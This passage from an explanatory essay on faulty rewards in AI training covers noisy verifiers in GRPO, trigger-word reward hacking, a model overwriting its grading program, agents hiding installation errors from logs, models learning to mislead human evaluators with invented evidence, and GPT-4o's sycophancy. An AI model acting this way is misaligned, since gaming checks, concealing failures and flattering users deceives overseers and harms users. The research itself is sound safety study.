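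The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where watering them brought a penalty that the robot never saw. The robot watered them about as often as it watered the plants. A more cautious version used 500 separately trained predictors and planned for the more pessimistic predictions. Both versions were also tested on unfamiliar plants. The cautious version watered the type that the original robot had watered most, but only about a fifth as often, and it did not neglect the familiar plants.

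A contract-review agent could make the same mistake as the robot with the cacti. Courts test only some clauses, so the agent would have to predict how they would rule on the others. If a new kind of price clause resembles a familiar one but works differently, the agent may confidently approve it.

### When feedback is too poor for learning

Partial monitoring is a more general theory of learning from incomplete feedback. In each round, the agent chooses an action and the world produces an outcome. The action and outcome together determine a loss and a signal, but the agent sees only the signal. The agent knows in advance which loss and signal go with each combination.

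The theory measures learning by regret, the agent's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. In *Partial Monitoring* (2014), Bartók, Foster and colleagues classified games with finitely many actions and outcomes by how fast regret must grow over T rounds, even with the best algorithm. A game's class depends only on its losses and signals.

Suppose a contract agent repeatedly decides whether to approve or flag a clause. The clauses all look alike, but some are harmful. Approving a harmful clause or flagging a harmless one gives a loss of 1, and a correct decision gives a loss of 0. Small changes to this game produce all four classes.

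| Class | Version of the game | Regret over T rounds | Rounds needed to halve the average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Flagging costs nothing even if the clause is harmless | 0 | None |
| Easy | The agent learns after each decision whether it was right | About √T | 4 times as many |
| Hard | The agent learns about a clause only by asking a lawyer instead of deciding, which costs 1 | About T^(2/3) | 8 times as many |
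| Hopeless | The agent never learns anything about the clauses | Proportional to T | No number is enough |

In the hard version, asking is never the best choice in any single round, because it carries the same penalty as a mistake. The agent has to ask often enough to learn what is usually right, but every question adds to its regret. If the penalty for asking were less than half the penalty for a mistake, asking would be the best choice when harmful and harmless clauses were about equally common, and the game would become easy.

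The hopeless version needs only two possible worlds. In one, 75% of the clauses are harmful and the agent should always flag; in the other, 25% are harmful and it should always approve. The wrong choice adds an average of 0.5 regret per round. Because the agent sees the same thing in both worlds, it must behave the same way in both. If it always flags, its average regret is 0 in the first world and 0.5 in the second. If it flags half the time, its average regret is 0.25 in both. No strategy, however much computing power it uses, can keep average regret below 0.25 in both worlds, so after 1,000 clauses the expected regret is at least 250 in one of them.

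This example has a clear definition of a mistake, but the agent never finds out whether it has made one. In practice, a language model starts with some knowledge of contracts, and clauses differ in ways that help it predict which are harmful. A senior lawyer's opinion would provide feedback and could move the task out of the hopeless class, if that opinion is closely enough related to what would happen to the client.

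## When reward errors slow learning and when they misdirect it

Even when every answer is either right or wrong, the checker can make mistakes. An answer key may contain an error, a program may treat "0.5" and "1/2" as different numbers, and a software test may miss a bug. Some of these mistakes only slow learning, while others teach the model to do the wrong thing.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between random and systematic errors. An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the answer is good or bad, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the question or the answer, such as the format or a particular word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, adds that a systematic false positive is exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce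 it.

Suppose a program checks whether a draft contract limits price increases. Its errors are random if a software fault loses one result in ten, and systematic if the program rejects drafts that state the limit in words rather than figures. If it accepts every draft containing the phrase "price cap", even "there is no price cap", the agent can exploit this by always writing the phrase.

### Why the sign of J matters

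Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to training with GRPO. Suppose a model attempts one problem many times, and a share p of its answers is bad. The checker accepts good answers at the true positive rate (TPR) and bad answers at the false positive rate (FPR). The difference between these rates is Youden's index, J = TPR − FPR. The derivation has four steps:

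1. The average score is q = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR.
2. Each score is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
3. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by σ. Good answers therefore get an average advantage of (TPR − q)/σ and bad answers get (FPR − q)/σ. The gap between them is J/σ.
4. Each update shifts probability between good and bad answers in proportion to this gap, so p changes at the rate

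dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) appears once because the algorithm learns by contrasting good answers with bad ones and needs both. It appears again because a given change in the model's parameters has less effect on a probability that is already close to 0 or 1.

J is the only part of the formula that can change sign, so its sign determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, bad answers become rarer and accuracy rises. If J is zero, accuracy only drifts by chance. If J is negative, bad answers come to dominate and accuracy collapses. An agent can learn to reverse the readings of a sensor that is always wrong, but GRPO cannot learn to reverse a reward that is always wrong, because the reward is its only information about the goal.

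For example, suppose the checker accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and 75% of the model's answers are bad. J is 0.6, the average score is 0.45 and σ is 0.497, so the advantage gap is about 1.21. With a perfect checker, J would be 1, σ would be 0.433 and the gap would be 2.31, so the model learns about half as fast with the imperfect one. Half of the accepted answers are wrong, but accuracy still rises because the checker is three times as likely to accept a good answer as a bad one.

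The result assumes that the errors are random, the updates are small, each problem is treated separately, and the model gets the problem right at least occasionally. The formula also leaves out GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model. With that penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training can't fully make up for the checker's errors.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly changed some of the unit-test results and trained five models for each combination of error rates. The untrained model solved 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt.

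| J | Bad programs accepted | Good programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

These results match the predicted directions. The theory also predicts that models trained with a positive J will eventually catch up with those trained on perfect scores. None of the positive-J models had caught up after two passes through the problems, but the experiment did not run long enough to test this prediction.

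False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J of 0.3, and σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, can explain why. If the model had a 12.8% chance of solving each problem, the advantage gap between correct and incorrect answers would be 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. False negatives make accepted answers rare, and GRPO gives rare successes a larger advantage. By the same formula, false positives should do less harm than false negatives once the model gets more than half of its answers right.

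### How often checkers err

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for many kinds of checker. The table shows three examples from mathematics, with J calculated from the two rates. The first two come from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. For the third, researchers made the bad answers by corrupting good ones.

| Checker | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
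| Program that compares answers with a key | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| General language model as judge | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, usually rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. How often this happens depends heavily on the program's settings. When researchers rewrote correct answers in mathematically equivalent forms, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

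Software tests more often accept bad programs, because they try only some of the possible inputs. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Adding tests can cause good programs to be rejected. When a language model wrote tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of them rejected the correct patch.

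Formal proofs have a similar weakness. The proof checker Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but the statement may not express the intended problem. An audit of five benchmarks found some statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove.

Language models that act as judges tend to accept too many wrong answers, although the reward model in the table is an exception. Some approve an answer that is just a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". Such answers raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

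Researchers usually measure these rates on a fixed set of answers, but a model's answers change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a test outside reinforcement learning in which a judge without an answer key accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a strong model's. A value of J measured before training may therefore soon be out of date.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

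Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors by adding them to a perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, which answered 20.6% of problems correctly at the start.

| The checker's error | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejected half of the good answers at random | 84.1% |
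| Accepted half of the bad answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejected good answers that used a common way of marking formulas | 85.2% |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepted every answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepted every answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

The two trigger words had very different effects because "python" changed the model's answers much more than "Certainly" did. With "Certainly", the model started its answers with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic as before. Once every answer contained the word, all answers got the same score and learning stopped. With "python", the model learned to write something that looked like a Python program and then made up the program's output. It could not run the program, so the results were almost always wrong.

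A low error rate at the start gives little protection against this. Suppose 5% of the bad answers contain "python" at first and the checker makes no other errors, so J is 0.95. An answer with the word always gets a reward of 1, while one without it gets 1 only if it is right. Training therefore makes the word more common until every answer contains it. The checker then accepts every answer, and J is zero.

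To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage that answers containing each trigger would get from a perfect checker, which they call the conditional advantage. It is negative if those answers are worse than average. They then trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases. A phrase with a negative value led to collapse if it was common at the start but usually died out if it was rare. Phrases with a positive value tended to stop progress early rather than reverse it.

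For example, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the initial answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. A model rewarded for this phrase kept repeating its instructions and ended at 2% accuracy. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of the initial answers. The model rewarded for it stopped using the phrase and reached 89% accuracy.

Fewer reward errors can even do more harm. The checker that accepted nearly correct answers allowed errors in both directions. When the researchers allowed errors in only one direction, either too high or too low, the checker accepted fewer bad answers, but accuracy was lower. They suggest that the one-sided error pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

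Systematic false negatives were less harmful because the model could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test where the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. However, if a checker rejects every answer to a category of questions, the model can't learn anything from those questions.

The same thing happens with checkers that researchers did not deliberately break. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained with a judge that could be fooled by opening phrases. Eventually, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In a third experiment, the model could overwrite the program that scored it, and did so in 99.9% of its attempts. Its real success rate was 1.2%.

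### When a proxy can be hacked

Researchers had studied faulty rewards in general before RLVR existed. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues showed that corrupted rewards in a few states can be enough to make an agent do almost as badly as possible, because the agent is drawn to the states where the reward is too high.

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues defined a proxy reward as hackable if some change of policy raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true reward. They proved that almost any proxy is hackable if the agent can choose any policy. The only exceptions are constant proxies and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

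A checker with random errors and a positive J is one of these exceptions. If a share a of the model's answers is good, the average score is

FPR + J × a

A policy can raise this average only by raising accuracy. With a systematic error, the score also depends on something else, such as how often the model writes "python", so a policy can raise the score without becoming more accurate.

Hackability means that a harmful change exists, but training may not find it. In a 2023 paper on the reward models used in RLHF, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as training continued, the reward model's score kept rising while the true quality of the outputs rose and then fell. This is called overoptimization.

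### Why some faulty rewards do little harm

Some large reward errors have small effects. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them, so that every wrong answer to those problems got 1 and every right answer got 0. With 40% of the problems reversed, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a best of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for accurate rewards.

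J is −1 for the reversed questions and +1 for the others, which gives an average of 0.2. The model can still learn because its skills carry over between questions and the accurate rewards outnumber the reversed ones. When the researchers reversed half of the questions, the accurate and reversed rewards cancelled out and training failed.

However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at only 30%, according to Gupta and Joshi, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute Qwen's tolerance to what it had learned before reinforcement learning. In support, they report rewarding Qwen only for using phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking its answers. Its accuracy reached 70.21%, then fell when its answers became so long that they were cut off.

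Errors in an answer key can do more harm than random errors. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own wrong answers, so training rewarded mistakes the model was already inclined to make. They found no safe level of error, and accuracy fell measurably even with 20–30% of the key wrong. Gupta and Joshi report an average loss across five benchmarks of 1.5 points with 10% of the key wrong and 9.8 points with all of it wrong. Even the larger loss is far from a collapse, perhaps because no single trick works on every question.

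In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied naturally occurring errors in software tests, having preregistered the main hypotheses and methods. Zhang trained small language models on 250 Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, which let many wrong programs through. The other was rewarded for passing about a hundred extra tests per task.

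After 400 steps, the models trained with the leaky tests were on average 0.20 percentage points worse on new tasks. The statistical upper limit for the difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point threshold Zhang had set for real harm. These figures are for the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. Two other models also stayed below the threshold.

The leaky tests did reward bad code. On the tasks Zhang had identified as leaky before training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Some of these programs were acceptable, because the extra tests had faults too. Zhang checked all 2,821 cases and judged about half of the programs to be wrong.

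But the share of such programs did not grow during training. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, and on the task that produced the most of them, all 55 wrong programs were different. In most groups that contained an accepted program, at least one accepted program was right. Accepted programs in the same group got the same advantage whether they were right or wrong, so GRPO reinforced the wrong ones no more strongly than the right ones.

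The harm therefore depends less on how many bad answers the checker accepts than on whether the model can easily learn to produce them. Writing "python" was one habit that worked on every question. The wrong programs that passed the leaky tests were real attempts with many different bugs, so the model had no common habit to learn from them, just as it has none to learn from random errors.

Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model trained for longer might still learn which inputs the tests leave out. Gupta and Joshi cite tests of 13 frontier models on tasks that involve software tools. Depending on the model, 0% to 22.3% of attempts exploited a flaw in the grading program. Zhang cites a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that a model that learns to hack its reward can also become misaligned in other ways.

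### Gains from random rewards

If rewards are completely random, J is zero and the model should not improve. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

Rulin Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clip function, which limits how much a word's probability can change in one update. If the limit on increases is 20%, a word with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%. A word at 90% never reaches the limit, because its probability cannot go above 100%. Random updates can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. This model tended to reason in a style like computer code, which worked well for mathematics.

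Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the model had already been trained on the test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, it could not complete any. When they trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards led to steady improvement. This also casts doubt on how far Lv and colleagues' results on MATH-500 apply to other tasks.

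*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead emphasises the model's strength. A strong model produces fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the paper calculates that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, and finds gains in other model families too.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) finds that none of these explanations is complete. It compares two versions of the OLMo-2 model, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly after it began training on more carefully selected data. Both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, that version improved by 13.7 points on average and the earlier one by 2.9. When the answers came from the earlier version, the later one improved by 4.5 points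 and the earlier one by 0.6. Answer quality cannot explain the differences between the versions, because both trained on the same answers. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation, because the test problems were newly generated.

Mao and colleagues conclude that the later version had abilities it was not yet fully using. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with meaningless text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The 68.5% came from the best of 32 runs, and results varied so widely between runs that a study with only a few could find either a large gain or none.

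Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the gains must come from what the model had already learned. This makes it harder to judge a checker by its results, because a model may improve even if the checker is useless. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing against a model trained with random rewards, testing more than one model family, and using problems newer than the models.

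### Remedies and their limits

If errors are random and their rates are known, developers can correct for them. One correction replaces each score r with

(r − FPR) / J

For the checker that accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, the corrected reward is 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 for an accepted answer and −0.3/0.6 = −0.5 for a rejected one. Good answers then average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and bad answers average 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0, as they would with a perfect checker. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) tested corrections of this kind on simple control tasks and Atari games, with both known and estimated error rates.

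With GRPO, developers have to apply this correction after the algorithm rescales the scores, because the rescaling would otherwise cancel it. The correction also magnifies chance variation when J is small. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points for such corrections with real answer checkers. But a related correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. Neither has been tested on exploitable false positives.

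Other remedies change the checker, the data or the way the model learns from its attempts. The table lists examples from Gupta and Joshi's review.

| Problem | Remedy | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker rejects good answers | A small language model reviews the rejected answers | Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 2.8 points, with 6% more time per step | Nobody reported how often the small model accepts bad answers |
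| Errors in the answer key | Check the key again | The only remedy that worked for this problem | Helps only with the answers that someone rechecks |
| Leaky software tests | Try 16 programs per task before training and repair the worst tests | Repairing 18 sets of tests would remove about half of the false positives | Better tests hardly improved Zhang's small models |
| Judge accepts trick answers | Train the judge to reject known tricks | Prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives | A new search found tricks that still worked 8.75% to 31% of the time |
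| Agent exploits the grading program | Close the loopholes | Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% | Each environment needs its own repairs |
| Model overwrites its grading program | Give less credit to attempts whose internal activity resembles a known shortcut | Such attempts fell from 99.9% to 24.9% | Needs access to the model's internals, and was tested on one exploit |

Developers can also use a more accurate checker for some of the training. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every tenth step restored most of the lost accuracy in cases where the faulty checker alone had stopped progress early, as with "Certainly". With "python", training still collapsed at that rate, and they had to use the perfect checker every second step to prevent it.

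Even then, the model usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker accepted all of these answers, so the model learned only from the steps with the perfect checker. Using a perfect checker occasionally works for arithmetic, where one is easy to build, but developers have no perfect checker for a five-year supply contract.

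## When the judge sees less than the agent

An expert with good judgement can still reward bad work if they see only part of it. A senior lawyer rating a redrafted supply contract may read the new text without knowing whether the agent opened the client's emails or guessed what was in them. When hidden facts like this make good and bad work look the same, the reward is ambiguous even if everyone agrees on the goal.

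Lang and Forré (2025) recount an example from 2017 in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Human evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback, so training rewarded the wrong movement.

### Feedback based on a belief

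Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from such evaluators. In their model, the agent sees the full state, and feedback arises in four steps:

1. The agent's attempt passes through a sequence of states s, which has a true return G(s). The evaluator sees only observations o, such as the lines of a log file.
2. The evaluator forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence of states that could explain the observations.
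3. The evaluator values the attempt at its expected return under this belief. Of two attempts, the one with the higher value is more likely to win the comparison.
4. RLHF fits a reward model to these comparisons as if the evaluator had seen everything, then trains the agent against it.

If the evaluator really does see everything, enough comparisons determine the true return up to a constant, which makes no difference to which policy is best. Otherwise, the reward model learns

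G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′)

where o is what the evaluator sees when s happens and the sum covers all sequences s′. This is how good the attempt looks. Training then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs, instead of J, the average true return.

Because this reward depends on someone else's belief, the agent can raise it by changing what that person sees.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

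The overestimation error of an attempt is how much better it looks than it is, and the underestimation error is how much worse it looks. At least one of the two is always zero. Lang and colleagues average these errors over a policy's attempts, which gives E⁺ for overestimation and E⁻ for underestimation, and use them to define two kinds of failure in comparison with the truly best policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs. The agent looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more.
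- Overjustification: the policy has a lower E⁻ but also a lower J. The agent corrects the evaluator's low opinion of its work, but the proof costs more than it is worth.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and then discuss what to do next, but instead spends the whole hour explaining. The adviser is better informed, but the two have no time left to plan.

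Their theorem covers cases where the best-looking policy is not truly the best and the truly best policy does not look the best. In every such case, the best-looking policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the definitions, which give

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs than the truly best policy but a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. It must therefore have either a larger E⁺, which is called deceptive inflation, or a smaller E⁻, which is called overjustification.

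The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that RLHF has unlimited comparisons, and that evaluators choose as described above. Real people are less consistent, but Lang and colleagues expect the practical problems to be at least as bad. The theorem also requires the evaluator's belief to stay the same while the policy changes. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would make no errors on average, so J_obs would equal J.

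The theorem does not imply that RLHF always goes wrong, since the best-looking policy can also be the best. It also does not require the agent to intend to deceive anyone, only to learn which behaviour gets better ratings.

### A log without an error message

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer. It first installs drivers for a graphics card, which earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for calculations. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure loses one more point.

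An open failure therefore has a total value of 1 − 5 = −4, and a hidden one has a value of −5. But after a hidden failure, the log contains only the message that the drivers are installed. It looks the same as if the agent had stopped at that point, which would be worth 1. An evaluator who considers both explanations equally likely values this log at

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2

The hidden failure looks 2 points better than an open one, although it is 1 point worse.

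The table shows the average value of three policies in two situations. Suspicion is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when it sees no message about CUDA.

| Policy | True value, 50% chance of success | How it looks, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% chance of success | How it looks, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
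| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When installing CUDA has a 50% chance of success, the agent should try it openly, but it learns to hide errors instead, which is called deceptive inflation. A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this, but only if their suspicion were above 5/6, or about 83%.

When the CUDA installation has only a 10% chance of succeeding, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But the highly suspicious evaluator thinks that an agent that stops has probably hidden a failure, so the agent learns to attempt the installation just to show that it is hiding nothing, which is overjustification. A more trusting evaluator would not help, because the agent would then learn to attempt the installation and hide any errors. Stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, while trying and hiding errors leaves it only after a failure and otherwise shows a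 success, so no level of suspicion makes stopping look best.

A second example shows that trust can also make an agent do too little. The agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a library for calculations. A successful NumPy installation produces no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log, which the user does not want to read. RLHF never selects the quiet installation, even when it is the best policy. If the evaluator doubts that silence means success, the agent learns to produce the log. If the evaluator trusts the silence, the agent learns to skip NumPy, because it gets credit for the installation anyway.

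### When several goals fit the same feedback

Developers could try to correct for what evaluators cannot see by modelling the evaluators' beliefs. Lang and colleagues found that feedback may not determine the goal even if developers know those beliefs exactly and have unlimited comparisons.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same message whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. If the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, the feedback reveals only the average of their values, which is 10. That average fits both the true goal, under which each is worth 10, and a goal under which a success is worth −80 without the command and 100 with it. Every comparison would come out the same under either goal, but an agent trained for the second would use the command. More ratings cannot distinguish the two goals, so a learning algorithm would need a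 further assumption.

In general, apart from a constant, two goals produce the same feedback if the difference between them averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation. The ambiguity vanishes when no such difference exists among the goals that rewards for individual states can express. In symbols, the condition is

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

Here im Γ is the set of returns that such rewards can produce, and ker B is the set of returns that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs.

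This condition holds when the evaluator sees the full state, but it can also hold when part of the state is hidden, as in the NumPy example. There, a silent log could mean that the agent succeeded or never tried. But comparing other attempts, whose outcomes are visible, shows what Python alone is worth. Suppose Python alone is worth 1 point, and the evaluator considers both explanations equally likely and values the silent log at 3.5. Python and NumPy together must then be worth 6, because the average of 1 and 6 is 3.5. Lang and colleagues also proved that when the condition holds, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the goal.

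They tested this with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the two examples. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. In the fourth, a CUDA case, the policy it learned still hid errors because of the remaining ambiguity. One of the three successes also had an ambiguous goal, and the researchers attributed that result to luck.

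### More convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested a similar effect with real people. They used RLHF on two models with 7 billion parameters, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Paid evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The evaluators could look at everything but did not have time to check it all. They had three minutes for a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests.

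For the question-answering model, the researchers tried two reward models. One predicted people's judgements of such answers, and the other predicted the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. For programs, they used a rule instead of a reward model. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its task, because their evaluators tended to check programs with two or three easy tests.

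| Reward in training | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the correctness of the models' answers. The question-answering model got better at defending wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they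 had not become careless.

When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being right, the answers improved and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But the models are small and old by current standards, and evaluators with more time or expertise might have done better.

The more recent *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late stage of one model's reinforcement learning. Researchers gave copies of the model opposite beliefs about whether its grader rewarded honesty or completing the task. The early version broke an explicit promise in 40% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and in 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late version's behaviour depended much more on this belief, and its rate fell to 9% when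 it expected a reward for honesty. Tests of whether the model would falsify logs showed the same pattern.

### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

User ratings contributed to a well-known failure in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

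In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to its early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably increased the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal the problem. The model generally did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable results and released the update, then began to withdraw it on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to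 give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

A user who rates an answer has not yet seen what happens after following its advice, so thumbs-up ratings come from a partial view. But some people may enjoy agreement so much that they would give the same ratings even if they saw the consequences. The episode also does not show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

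Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that human preferences are not the main source of sycophancy. They measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three benchmarks. After the stage in which models learn to imitate good answers, sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

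This makes it unlikely that feedback created most of the sycophancy in these models. It does not rule out OpenAI's explanation, because Yang and colleagues studied training on fixed sets of preferences, not a reward based on the ratings of ChatGPT's users. Clearer rewards did not always reduce sycophancy either. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a final stage of RLVR.

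### Feedback after the consequences

One remedy is to ask for a rating only after the evaluator knows the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with a chatbot that advises customers in an online shop. The chatbot sees the full list of product features, but the customer has to ask about them. In one case, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the three on offer had it, when none did.

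Immediate ratings depend on what the customer expects from a purchase, and the chatbot can influence these expectations. In the new method, the customer first makes a decision, a simulator works out the result without seeing what the chatbot said, and the customer then gives a rating. The chatbot can no longer improve its score by making a bad product sound good. Even if the simulator is inaccurate, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer, although the simulator's mistakes can still reward bad advice.

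During training, a language model played the customer. With immediate feedback, ratings rose while the actual benefit to the customer fell below zero. With delayed feedback, both rose. Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people. They measured benefit on a scale from −1, for a product that did not meet the customer's requirement, to 1, for the cheapest one that did, with 0 for buying nothing.

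| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly the same, so a company that collected only those would not have noticed which chatbot was better.

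The method worked well here partly because the simulator only had to check a product's features. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating could not reflect whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. For a five-year supply contract, a simulator would have to predict deliveries, disputes and perhaps a court's decision. Ratings based on real consequences would be more reliable but could take years to collect, and it may be unethical to let people suffer from bad advice to get them.

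### Modelling the evaluator or revealing more

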